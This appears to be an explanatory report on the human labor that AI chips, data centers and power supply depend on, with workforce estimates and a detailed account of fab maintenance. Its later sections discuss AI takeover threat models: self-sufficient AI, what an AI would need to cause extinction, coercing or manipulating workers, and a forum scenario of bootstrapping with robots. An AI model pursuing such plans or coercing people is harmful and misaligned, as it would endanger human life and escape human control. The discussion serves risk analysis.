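# The human labor that AI's chips, data centers and power supply still require

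## The chain from quartz to a running AI system, and the people in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents are software that runs on specialized chips. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings full of computers, which need cooling equipment and a steady supply of electricity. People mine the raw materials, run the chip factories, wire the buildings, operate the power plants and replace the parts that fail. Machines help with nearly all of this work, but no stage yet runs for long without people.

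How much AI depends on human labor has become a question in AI safety, because an AI that eliminated people before it could do their work would lose the hardware it runs on. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would cut that sector's output by 100%, today as in the past. The rest of this section follows one AI chip from the ground to a working data center and names the people it depends on.

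### From quartz to a finished chip

Silicon, the raw material for chips, makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, where it is bound with oxygen and other elements in minerals called silicates, according to the US Geological Survey's *Silicon Statistics and Information* page. Furnace operators heat quartz or quartzite in electric arc furnaces to get silicon metal, most of which goes to makers of aluminum alloys and silicones. Chemical-plant operators purify a small quantity into polysilicon, the grade that chips and solar cells require. This is the first difficult step. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, mentions an American facility whose owner announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop making polysilicon because it had failed to reach the quality and volume its customer wanted.

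The polysilicon then has to become a single crystal. Crystal growers melt it in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400°C, dip a small seed crystal into the melt and draw it slowly upward while it turns, so that the silicon solidifies on it as a cylindrical ingot. An impure crucible would contaminate the melt, and each crucible can be used only once. In chipmaking, the high-purity quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, is used mainly for these crucibles, though short accounts of the chain, including Cotra's, tend to describe it as the material of the wafer itself.

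Miners at Spruce Pine dig out the quartz together with feldspar and mica, and plant workers crush, wash and sort the rock before further physical, chemical and thermal treatment. The American Ceramic Society says the site supplies roughly 70 to 90% of the world's crucible-grade quartz and that advanced chip production would halt within months if shipments stopped. Goodin (2026) is more cautious in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reporting that the United States probably leads production but that Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce high-purity quartz. In 2025 China announced deposits that reached 99.995 to 99.998% purity in first tests, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. Manufactured quartz could replace natural quartz at a much higher price. Neither Goodin nor the Society gives a figure for crucible stocks, so the Society's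 estimate of "within months" is a guess.

Saws slice the ingot into thin discs called wafers, and other machines clean and polish them while technicians watch. The wafers then go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on them in hundreds of steps. Each kind of step has its own machine, called a process tool. One projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, another etches the pattern into the surface, and another polishes the surface flat. The wafer then goes through the machines again for the next layer. The finest patterns require an EUV scanner, a lithography machine that prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these scanners.

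Fab technicians have the central job here, which is keeping the process tools running. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Semiconductor Processing Technicians* lists their duties as loading wafers, monitoring and adjusting the equipment, repairing it during production, looking for flaws under a microscope, and testing the finished chips. Fabs run around the clock, so the work includes nights and weekends. On-the-job training typically lasts one month to one year. Technicians rely on process engineers, who use the data technicians collect to find out why something has gone wrong, and on field service engineers, who work for the tool makers and install, repair and upgrade the machines at the fab.

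An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages today's leading AI chips by placing the logic die and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon. Packaging technicians run and inspect the machines that join these parts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's capacity for this kind of packaging and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. If AI ran short of logic dies, manufacturers could in principle divert production from phones and laptops. This kind of packaging has hardly any other customers to take capacity from, so losing packaging workers would affect AI almost immediately. In its supply model, Epoch AI assumes a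 manufacturing lag of 12 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory.

### From chip to running system

Assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in trays and the trays in racks. An executive of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, told Fast Company Middle East that a tray of its Vera Rubin system takes five minutes to assemble, down from two to three hours for earlier trays, and that a factory new to the job has a 95% chance of getting it right the first time. These are the vendor's own figures for one component, but they show that designers can save labor without better robots by changing the product until a simple machine can build it.

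Besides the racks, a data center needs network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery and the building itself. Epoch AI leaves all of these out of its chip costs, but workers have to install or build them. Electricians run the cables and connect the switchgear. Pipefitters build the cooling loops, which matter more now that racks such as Vera Rubin use liquid cooling, according to NVIDIA. Before the building goes into service, engineers commission it by testing its power, cooling and controls together, since equipment that works alone may still fail in combination.

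Power-plant operators run the generators that supply the data center with electricity. System operators in control rooms balance supply and demand and keep the grid within safe limits. Line workers repair power lines when storms bring them down. Inside the data center, facility technicians look after the pumps, chillers and backup power.

When a chip, power supply, pump or network cable fails, a data-center technician finds the fault and replaces the part. The data center can do this on its own while it has spares. Once they run out, replacements have to come from a factory, so even a running system still depends on the whole chain back to the crucible.

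### Operating, maintaining and expanding

AI depends on the jobs along the chain in different ways, according to how soon problems would appear if the work stopped. Operations must continue every hour, while maintenance can be delayed, but only for weeks or months. Expansion is needed only for growth, so existing facilities would keep running without it.

| Place | Operating | Maintaining | Expanding |
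|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Monitoring process tools, correcting settings, clearing stoppages | Preventive maintenance: cleaning, changing parts and re-testing before a tool fails | Building new fabs and installing their tools |
| Data center | Monitoring power and cooling, answering alarms | Replacing failed servers, pumps and batteries | Wiring and commissioning new halls |
| Power supply | Running plants, balancing supply and demand | Overhauling generators, repairing lines and transformers | Building plants, lines and substations |

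The boundaries are rough. A fallen power line that supplies a data center needs attention within hours, though line repair in general belongs under "maintaining".

How quickly a loss of workers matters also depends on which part of the chain one considers. A fab without technicians would soon stop making chips, but an AI system already running in a data center could continue for some time on the chips it has. For that system, all of the fab's work, including the night shift, counts as expanding until enough hardware has failed that new chips are needed for upkeep. A loss of grid balance would affect it within minutes or hours, depending on its backup power. The 100% in Cotra's newsletter therefore refers to how much output would eventually be lost. It doesn't measure how fast, which differs enormously from one job to the next.

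Cotra makes a similar distinction in a January 2026 post. To keep running, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the physical infrastructure that sustains them. To multiply, they could at first distill themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. When those software gains ran out, they would need new chips, buildings and power stations. An AI that stayed at its present size would always need the operating jobs done, but it could put off the expanding jobs for a long while.

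### Unwritten knowledge and capable hands

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to. One example is crystal growing, which the American Ceramic Society describes as art as much as science. It says growers apprentice themselves to master growers and take a long time to perfect the technique. A manual can list temperatures and pulling speeds, but apprentices learn the rest by working beside someone who has grown many crystals.

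Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, extends the point to the whole industry in a conversation with Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Suppose every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like "this machine needs these settings or that problem occurs". The figure is a guess, and he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Eight billion people could still do manual work in this scenario, so the fabs would stay shut because of missing knowledge.

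Physical skill is a separate obstacle. An AI might have a complete written procedure for changing a part inside a process tool but no body able to carry it out. Lee points to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. Lee also points to durability, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker, however well it moves on the first day. In the opposite arrangement, an AI could supply the knowledge and direct untrained people wearing cameras and earpieces to do the physical work.

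The two obstacles call for different remedies. On knowledge, Cotra replies to Lee that either companies will train AI systems on what the Taiwanese specialists do, because automating it pays, or the systems will become intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Neither would make robots' bodies sturdier, and better robots would still need the settings for a particular machine. Cotra suspects, though, that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If so, progress in AI would reduce both obstacles. Lee gives the body more weight. The obstacles also overlap somewhat, because part of what an experienced technician knows is how a correctly seated part feels, and an AI speaking into a novice's earpiece cannot pass on what nobody has been able to put into words.

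### Self-sufficient AI

All these dependences would end with what Cotra's January 2026 post calls a self-sufficient AI population. Cotra defines this as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure (the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry) such that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The definition covers all three kinds of work, including expansion, so surviving on existing hardware would not be enough.

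Whether AI still needs people depends on deployment as well as capability. Cotra imagines AI systems that could run every part of the chain if somebody put them in charge of it, in a world where people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the systems might not manage to build and place enough robots before the grid failed. Testing what a model can do therefore can't settle the question without evidence of who is doing the work in the plants.

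Cotra counts this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects the gap between ability and use to be short. She argues that AI companies, fabs and tool makers will race to automate as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee is less sure of the incentive. If a fab without people ran no faster, its owner would save little besides some salaries. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but wonders whether the real constraint is expertise that is hard to move from Taiwan. Clara Collier, who interviewed them for the magazine *Asterisk*, raised a harder case for Cotra, the thousands of upstream components whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra answers that general-purpose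 robots could automate this work without a separate business case for each task. This disagreement partly explains why their forecasts differ. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

It might be hard to tell when machines become self-sufficient. Planned Obsolescence uses the word "adequacy" for the point when machines alone could first produce anything in a sector, however slowly and badly. Nobody would hand a sector over to machines that were only just adequate, so nobody would find out that they had reached that point. Cotra likewise expects a period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the chain and no one can say how replaceable they are.

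AI's dependence on human labor bears on takeover risk because, in Cotra's account, AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, reached a compatible result when his team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction at all. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists what it would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal its actions, and the capacity to carry on without human support. It would need that last capacity because extinction would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

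AI's dependence on human labor protects people less than it may seem to. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them, and that the systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing those people. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep workers alive and working, but it does not give the workers control. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to put safety measures in place. Much depends on how many workers an AI would need. If it needed millions, it would have to hold a large part of an economy together. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

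## How many people the chain employs

Statistical offices count workers by employer and by occupation. Neither category shows whether a technician's chips end up in phones or in AI data centers, so an estimate of the AI workforce has to start from whole workforces and take a share of each:

N = Σ (Wᵢ × aᵢ)

Here i runs over the links of the chain (chipmakers, tool makers, data centers, power companies and so on), Wᵢ is the number of people who work in link i, and aᵢ is the share of that link's output that serves AI. If a fab employs 2,000 people and a tenth of its chips go to AI, it adds 200 people to the total.

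The result depends on how one measures output. AI chips are expensive, so they make up more of a chipmaker's revenue than of its wafers. AI's share also varies by product within the industry. It takes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but only a small part of its advanced logic, and companies that make high-bandwidth memory usually make ordinary memory too. Hours of labor would be the best measure, since the formula divides up labor, but chipmakers don't normally publish hours by product.

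One also has to avoid counting people twice. A field service engineer who works every day in a TSMC fab belongs to ASML's headcount. An electrician who looks after a data center may be included in both a count of data-center staff and a national count of electricians.

### Three places to stop counting

The narrowest count includes only direct workers, meaning the people who make the chips, build and service the tools, build and run the data centers, and supply them with power.

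A wider count would include suppliers. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. If each had ten people working on ASML's orders (a hypothetical figure), that would add 51,000 people, more than ASML itself employs. TSMC lists five major suppliers each for raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies. Memory makers also need titanium, gold wire and printed circuit boards. Each of these suppliers has its own suppliers, including the mines that produce gold for the wire.

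The widest count takes in the whole economy that feeds, houses, heals and teaches everyone else. Suppose that supporting one worker takes the labor of c other workers, who need the same support themselves. The total is then

N × (1 + c + c² + …) = N / (1 − c)

The count doubles if c is 0.5 and grows tenfold if c is 0.9. The value of c depends on how well people live. It would be close to 1 in a society that spends nearly all its labor on its own consumption, and far lower for a workforce that got only food and shelter. Estimates for the whole economy can therefore vary widely even if they start from the same number of direct workers.

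In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. There is no natural dividing line, so the choice of whom to count depends on the question. The direct workers are the ones to count when asking whose absence would stop the fabs next month. Asking whether AI could do without human society for decades requires also counting at least the suppliers, as well as the wider economy for as long as any of the workers are human.

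### The headcounts

Chipmakers publish their staff numbers in some detail. TSMC had 91,353 employees at the end of February 2026, including 25,094 technicians. SK hynix, a Korean memory chipmaker, had 47,639 full-time employees a month later, according to *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), its filing for a US share offering.

Samsung's chip workers are harder to count because the company also makes phones and appliances. Its *Business Report* lists 56,154 men and 21,910 women in the chip division at the end of 2025, a total of 78,064. That figure includes employees on leave but covers only Korea. Across all its businesses, not only chips, Samsung had about 135,000 employees outside Korea in 2025, and roughly 44,000 people employed by other firms worked for it in Korea.

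The best global number for data centers is a forecast. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a study for the advisory organization Uptime Institute, forecast that staffing needs would rise from about 2.0 million full-time equivalents (40 hours of work a week each) in 2019 to nearly 2.3 million in 2025. The researchers modeled existing and planned data centers of different types and sizes, then estimated the labor, including contractors, that each would need in more than 230 job roles, from design and construction to daily operation. Most of the work was in operations, and over 165,000 of the full-time equivalents were in controls and monitoring.

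Ascierto and colleagues published the forecast in January 2021, before the current boom in AI data centers, which probably makes it too low. They also assumed that every site would be well run and fully staffed, which would tend to make it too high. But in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025*, nearly two-thirds of operators reported trouble keeping staff, finding qualified candidates, or both.

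| Workforce | Date | Where | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 28 February 2026 | Worldwide, mostly Taiwan | 91,353 |
| SK hynix | 31 March 2026 | Korea 35,321; China 11,333; United States 591; elsewhere 394 | 47,639 |
| Samsung, chip division | 31 December 2025 | Korea only | 78,064 |
| ASML | 2025 | Worldwide, based in the Netherlands | Over 44,000 full-time equivalents |
| Data-center staff (Ascierto and colleagues) | 2025, forecast in 2021 | Worldwide | Nearly 2.3 million full-time equivalents |

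The four companies together employ about 261,000 people, roughly a tenth of the combined total. The combined total is far from complete, even for direct workers. It leaves out other chipmakers such as Micron, the other large tool makers, the factories that assemble servers, and everyone who generates and delivers electricity, including power-plant operators, system operators and line workers. It includes electricians only where Ascierto and colleagues counted them as data-center staff.

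### A low and a high estimate

Estimating the AI workforce from these headcounts requires assuming what share of each company's workers to count, because none of the companies in the table publishes a figure that would establish it. Two customers accounted for 19% and 17% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the larger one's purchases had more than doubled within a year. But TSMC doesn't name them, and a large customer may buy chips for many purposes. In the same year TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, including makers of phones, cars and household electronics.

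All the percentages below are therefore assumptions. The low figure for TSMC is slightly below Epoch AI's 12% for advanced logic because TSMC also makes older kinds of chips. The high figure reflects AI chips' large share of TSMC's revenue and packaging work. The percentages for SK hynix are higher because it makes high-bandwidth memory. ASML's percentages roughly follow those of its customers.

| Workforce | Assumed AI share, low | People | Assumed AI share, high | People |
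|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 10% | 9,100 | 50% | 45,700 |
| SK hynix | 20% | 9,500 | 60% | 28,600 |
| Samsung, chip division | 10% | 7,800 | 40% | 31,200 |
| ASML | 10% | 4,400 | 50% | 22,000 |
| Data-center staff | 5% | 115,000 | 30% | 690,000 |
| Total | | 145,800 | | 817,500 |

The chain employs somewhere between 150,000 and 820,000 people across these five workforces. Data centers account for about four-fifths of the total at both ends of that range, so the result depends mostly on their headcount, which is the least certain of the five, and the guessed share by which it is multiplied. Each percentage point in that share changes the total by 23,000 people, nearly as many as all of TSMC's technicians.

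Some evidence suggests that AI accounts for well under half of data-center staff. Uptime Institute found in 2025 that 45% of computing workloads still ran in companies' own facilities, and most of this is presumably ordinary business computing. The remaining 55% includes websites, video, online storage and business software as well as AI. AI's share of the staff could be even smaller than its share of the computing, because Ascierto and colleagues found that corporate data centers tend to be small and need more people for their size than the giant sites of cloud companies.

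The missing workforces would raise the total, but they seem unlikely to raise it to tens of millions. They would have to add more than 9 million AI workers to bring even the high estimate up to 10 million. If we also assume that a twentieth of their output serves AI, they would need to total more than 180 million people. A total in the tens of millions has to come from a wider boundary or a different way of counting.

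### A tenth of the output, far more than a tenth of the crew

The formula also assumes that a workforce can be divided in proportion to its output, a flaw that better data would not fix. A fab that sends a tenth of its chips to AI would need more than a tenth of its workers to make those chips alone.

A more realistic description splits the crew into a fixed part and a part that varies with production:

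C(q) = F + v × q

The crew is C = F + vq, where F is the number of people needed to run the place at all, v is the number of additional people needed at full production, and q is output as a fraction of full production. If 1,200 of the 2,000 employees in the earlier fab example belong to the fixed part, then at a tenth of full output the fab needs those 1,200 plus a tenth of the other 800, or 1,280 people. The proportional formula gives 200. The 1,200 is an invented figure, but any large fixed part has a similar effect.

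Shift work is one reason to expect much of the headcount to stay fixed as output changes. SK hynix runs its fabs 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, in three eight-hour shifts. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. The number of posts depends more on the machines than on the number of wafers, because someone has to be able to clear a stoppage on a process tool whether it handles ten AI wafers a day or a thousand. Every chip needs all the steps, so a small batch requires nearly the same range of machines and specialists as a large one.

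TSMC's recent growth also suggests that staffing is only loosely tied to output. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, its workforce grew by 8% and its number of technicians by 2%, while revenue rose by 32% in Taiwan dollars. Higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products must explain part of the gap, so these figures don't show how many workers TSMC needs regardless of output. But they make it doubtful that halving production would let TSMC do without half its technicians.

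Data centers have minimum crews too. Ascierto and colleagues note that every data center needs certain roles, such as electrician and IT hardware technician, whatever its size. One person at a small site may fill several of these roles, so the researchers assigned part of a person's time to each. This suits a labor forecast but doesn't show the minimum crew. An electrician needed for two hours a week adds a twentieth of a job to the forecast, but the site still has to find an electrician.

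The proportional formula works best when a link in the chain consists of units that can be shut down separately. If a company with ten identical fabs needed only a tenth of their output, it could close nine and run the tenth at full capacity with its full crew, and the formula would be about right. Data centers are mostly separable in this way. An AI company's computing halls can keep running while a bank's server room stands empty, so counting a share of all data-center staff is reasonable. Chipmakers are only partly separable. SK hynix could shut the fabs that make flash storage and keep those that make the memory for AI chips, but it could not run a fifth of one fab with a fifth of the crew. The formula works least well for ASML, which is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and for regional grids, because system operators have to balance the whole grid whatever fraction of the electricity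 goes to AI.

If AI needed the entire staff of the four companies but only its share of the data-center staff, the estimate would rise to between 376,000 and 951,000 people. The chip part would grow from 31,000 in the low case to 261,000, while the data-center part would not change.

The full headcount, in turn, is too high an estimate. Many people at these companies develop the next generation of chips, plan new factories, sell products or manage the others, and an AI that only wanted to keep making today's chips could do without most of them for years. It would need the technicians, who make up 27% of TSMC's staff, and many of the engineers, but probably not everyone. The minimum crew of the four companies is therefore likely well above the proportional share and below the full headcount.

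### Tens of millions, or a few dozen robots

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population. In her conversation with Lee, she says she doesn't know the number, and she gives no breakdown. She wants a detailed map of the machines, power plants and people behind AI, and a running count of how many humans "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". That count depends on the minimum crews needed, including at least those at suppliers. Her figure is at least ten times the direct workforces counted above, but this doesn't refute it. With the multiplier for the whole economy, 951,000 direct workers become about 10 million people when c reaches 0.9. Her guess is plausible if it includes the people who support the workers, but looks high if it covers only those whose jobs are in the chain.

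Lee agrees with her about the present. He also estimates tens of millions for a different case, in which an AI directs willing people through cameras and earpieces, though he later widens this to between millions and hundreds of millions. He bases his reasoning on jobs that need someone on site, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables, and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect them. A machine may do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest, and if the material comes from a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile.

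The minimum crew applies at each site, so the number of sites sets a floor on employment, however little work there is at each. If a million sites each needed one person on hand around the clock, the floor would be 4.2 million people, most of them idle most of the time. The real number of sites is unknown, and the floor would also depend on how many faults could wait for a traveling repair crew.

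Lee's argument covers all of modern civilization and its products, so his examples are weaker evidence of what AI needs than they seem. Much of the fiber in crawl spaces connects homes and offices, and much of the timber goes into houses and paper. An AI that didn't care about human customers could let much of that work lapse, but it would still need copper, cables to its own data centers, and people at the mines it used. Lee's argument therefore supports a large minimum workforce for keeping the present economy running. The minimum for keeping only AI running would be smaller, but nobody has worked out by how much.

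At the other extreme, a participant in an online forum discussion of AI takeover suggested that an AI could start with a few dozen "human-level" robots, a factory to build more of them, and one data center with a power plant to run it. This estimate covers even less of the chain than the count of direct workers does, because it describes a single site at the start of an expansion. It doesn't include a fab, so the AI would have to run on chips that people had already made. The robots are also hypothetical, since "human-level" means that each could do whatever a skilled person can. The same participant thought the plan would be quite hard to carry out within a year for lack of robotics, and doubted that even 10,000 existing robots would make it easy to survive for more than a few years and eventually build new chips.

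The robot factory is the weakest item on the list, because it needs motors, bearings, sensors, batteries and chips from elsewhere, and each of these has its own suppliers. Another participant replied that the AI would inherit everything people had left behind, including warehouses full of unused hardware. Salvage could substitute for suppliers for some time, and while it lasted, the few dozen robots would have to do only the work of one site. After that they would have to replace the supply chain, and the number needed would begin to rise back toward Cotra's.

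## Running and repairing a chip factory

In a modern fab, automated systems carry wafers between process tools. People step in mostly when a tool has failed or is due for cleaning. The number of technicians a fab needs therefore depends on how often its tools stop and how much manual work it takes to restart them.

### The start of a shift

Wafers travel in sealed carriers that hold up to 25 of them. Small vehicles on ceiling rails lower a carrier onto a tool, and the tool's robot takes the wafers out one at a time. A vehicle collects the carrier afterward. Scheduling software picks the next tool based on which tools are free, which ones the engineers have approved for the step, how urgent the order is, and how long a freshly treated surface can wait before it degrades. The tool then runs a recipe, a stored list of gas flows, pressures, temperatures and power levels, while sensors record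 the actual values.

In *A Day in the Life of a SkyWater Maintenance Technician*, Siem describes the routine at SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker where he has worked for nearly 24 years. Technicians' shifts last twelve hours and overlap by fifteen minutes, and the outgoing crew begins the next crew's shift by passing on the problems it hasn't solved. Siem then talks to the lead operator, so that he doesn't shut down a machine that production urgently needs, and ranks his work orders using a list of stopped machines. Some of the work is preventive maintenance, which Townshend, in *Maintenance Mindset*, advises chip factories to time around the production cycle. The rest is unplanned, and at Polar Semiconductor, another American chipmaker, every technician carries a phone that rings when one of their machines goes down, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* (2025).

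SkyWater and Polar make older kinds of chips than the ones in AI data centers, and their factory floors are less automated than TSMC's. Repairs follow much the same order at all three companies.

### From alarm to diagnosis

Suppose a technician is called because a plasma etcher has shut down. An etcher uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut patterns into a wafer inside a vacuum chamber. Fault-detection software stopped the tool because the chamber's pressure differed too much from readings in earlier good runs. The technician has several possible causes to consider. Air may be leaking in, the pump may be weakening, or a valve may be sticking. The chamber may also be fine and the gauge wrong.

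The technician tries the easiest checks first, starting with the tool's repair history. Siem's crew ends each shift by recording the parts it replaced and anything odd it noticed, so the next person can see whether the same valve stuck last month. The technician then turns to schematics and instruments. SkyWater's technicians measure input voltages with a multimeter and check the positions stored in a wafer-handling robot. The cause may also lie outside the cleanroom, in the "subfab" that houses the supporting equipment. Polar Semiconductor's job advertisement *Equipment Maintenance Technician* (2024) is for a separate technician to maintain the gas cabinets, chemical delivery and exhaust treatment there.

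The process engineer, meanwhile, decides which wafers to scrap, which to inspect and which to release. Some were in the chamber when it stopped, and others went through in the hours before, when the pressure may already have been slightly off. The engineer also has to consider whether the etcher caused the problem, since a badly deposited film from an earlier step can look like a bad etch.

### Inside the chamber

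A restart clears many stoppages, but others require someone to open the machine. Routine cleaning does too, because every etch leaves some residue on the chamber walls. The tool can burn off part of this residue by itself. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning*, a guide from an equipment maker, mentions running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every 10 hours of processing. Eventually, though, a technician has to do a "wet clean" by hand with solvents, and the tool produces nothing in the meantime. Semiconductor Digest's *Lam Research takes uniformity control to the edge* explains that finer chips need more wet cleans because the chamber slowly drifts from its standard condition, and tighter tolerances allow less drift before a wet clean has to restore it.

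Before opening the chamber, the technician shuts off and purges the process gases, cuts and locks the high-voltage supply, waits for hot parts to cool, and lets in nitrogen until the pressure inside matches the room's. Some jobs require a respirator. In another advertisement, Polar Semiconductor asks for people who can work in areas with high voltage and toxic gases, use pliers and screwdrivers precisely, kneel or stoop in confined spaces, and lift up to 50 pounds (23 kg).

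The technician then removes the parts worn by the plasma, such as the ring around the wafer's edge. Plasma-Therm notes that fitting clean spares can be quicker than cleaning the old parts on the spot, because someone can clean the old parts later while the tool runs. The technician wipes the walls with acetone, water and isopropanol. In *Best practices for chamber cleaning RIE/ICP/DRIE PPE*, a mailing-list discussion among research laboratories, one contributor reports using a different wipe for the lab's more sensitive etcher and checking the other etcher for stray pieces of sponge.

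After seating the seals and parts and tightening the bolts evenly, the technician closes the chamber, pumps out the air and tests for leaks by measuring how fast the pressure rises with the pump shut off. The lab in that discussion keeps the chamber at its lowest pressure for at least 30 to 40 minutes before testing, and accepts a rise of no more than 0.4 millitorr a minute (a millitorr is about a millionth of atmospheric pressure). Production fabs set their own limits. If a leak appears right after maintenance, Plasma-Therm's *how to resolve vacuum chamber issues* advises checking the seals in the joints the technician opened. Technicians use a helium detector for leaks too small to find this way.

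A chamber can pass the leak test and still be unfit for production, because opening it lets in moisture. An article in Semiconductor Digest recommends measuring which gases remain during the pump-down and using the results to improve the recovery procedure. In work presented in 2002 at the *AVS 49th International Symposium*, researchers found that particles in an etch chamber increased drastically after a wet clean, and inferred that moisture had activated a reaction between the fluorine-containing gas and the chamber wall. With conventional maintenance, the particles took 30 hours to fall to an acceptable number, but an added drying step shortened this. Wiping is a small part of such a job, so a robot that only wiped faster would save little time.

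Finally, the technician runs test wafers, and the process engineer compares their particle counts, etch rate and evenness with the chamber's normal results. If they match, the engineer returns the tool to production and the scheduling software starts sending it carriers again.

### How a small error becomes lost yield

Siem says the hard part of the job is "managing particles", which technicians can't see and have to trace to a root cause. *Microcontamination control in a Lam 4400 plasma etcher* (Bhagvat, Cusack and Anderson, 1997) describes one such cause. Fluorine plasma was reacting with the chamber's aluminum parts, and the resulting particles blocked the etch wherever they landed. The fab had to clean the chamber after fewer than 500 wafers and scrapped up to 2.5% of its wafers. The particles also made it harder to find the sources of defects at later steps. The team eventually cut the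 defects fifteenfold.

A simple model shows what such particles cost. If fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter, added up over all the steps. Suppose a badly cleaned chamber adds 0.01 defects per square centimeter. A 1 cm² phone chip loses about 1% of its yield. An 8 cm² chip, roughly the size of the largest AI dies, loses nearly 8%. Designers soften the blow by switching off faulty parts of a large chip and selling the rest, but AI chips are still unusually sensitive to poor maintenance.

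Losses also build up over hundreds of steps. If each of 500 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 61% of the chips would survive, though no single technician or engineer would see much wrong.

The damage may stay hidden for weeks. Fabs inspect only a sample of wafers during production, and some defects show up only in electrical tests of the finished chips. If a chamber etches 10 wafers an hour, a fault that an inspection catches after two days leaves 480 wafers suspect. A fault that goes unnoticed until the final test eight weeks later leaves over 13,000 suspect. A technician who has just closed a chamber gets no immediate sign that the job went badly, so the skill is slow for people to learn and would be slow for a robot to learn too.

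### What machines already do

| Work | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moving wafers | Ceiling vehicles and robots inside the tools | Freeing stuck carriers, repairing the vehicles |
| Scheduling | Software assigns wafers to tools | Setting priorities, approving tools for a step |
| Detecting faults | Sensors and software stop a tool | Judging whether an alarm is real |
| Diagnosis | Software narrows down likely causes | Measuring, isolating parts, testing an explanation |
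| Cleaning | Plasma cleaning with the chamber closed | Wet cleans, with few exceptions |
| Replacing parts | A few standard tasks on some tools | Nearly everything else |
| Return to production | Automatic measurement of test wafers | Releasing the tool, finding out why it failed a test |

Automation is advancing fastest in diagnosis, which is largely a matter of reading data. Lam Research, a large American maker of etching and deposition tools, sells software that analyzes the data from every wafer to shorten troubleshooting, its chief executive told investors (MarketBeat, *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). Better diagnosis would mean that a fab needs fewer engineers and that technicians open chambers unnecessarily less often, but someone would still have to replace failed parts such as valves.

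### Dextro

Lam also sells the best-documented attempt to automate the handwork, a maintenance robot called Dextro. Before Dextro, only humans could do these tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. Lam introduced it in December 2024 and said several advanced fabs were already using it. *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) describes a cart-mounted robot arm with a reach of 85 cm and a payload of 5 kg. A fab buys one cart for many tools because a separate robot at each would cost too much. The cart docks with an etcher that is already offline, and a technician or engineer then operates the robot remotely.

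At launch, Dextro had three tasks:

- It installs and compresses parts that wear out. Lam claims more than twice the accuracy of manual work, which improves the etch at the wafer's edge.
- It tightens the high-precision bolts that seal the vacuum. Technicians get up to 5% of these wrong by hand, according to Lam, and a badly tightened bolt can upset the chamber's temperature.
- It removes polymer from the chamber's side walls without anyone having to dismantle the lower chamber. A person doing this needs heavy breathing protection.

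If each bolt independently had a 5% chance of being done wrong, a chamber with 20 such bolts (a hypothetical number) would have a 36% chance of having them all done right. This would explain why Lam started with such a dull task. But the accuracy figures come from Lam, which sells the robot. The launch announcement, reported in detail in Shen's *Lam introduces collaborative robot to boost fab efficiency*, doesn't say how many jobs Lam measured or how experienced the technicians were.

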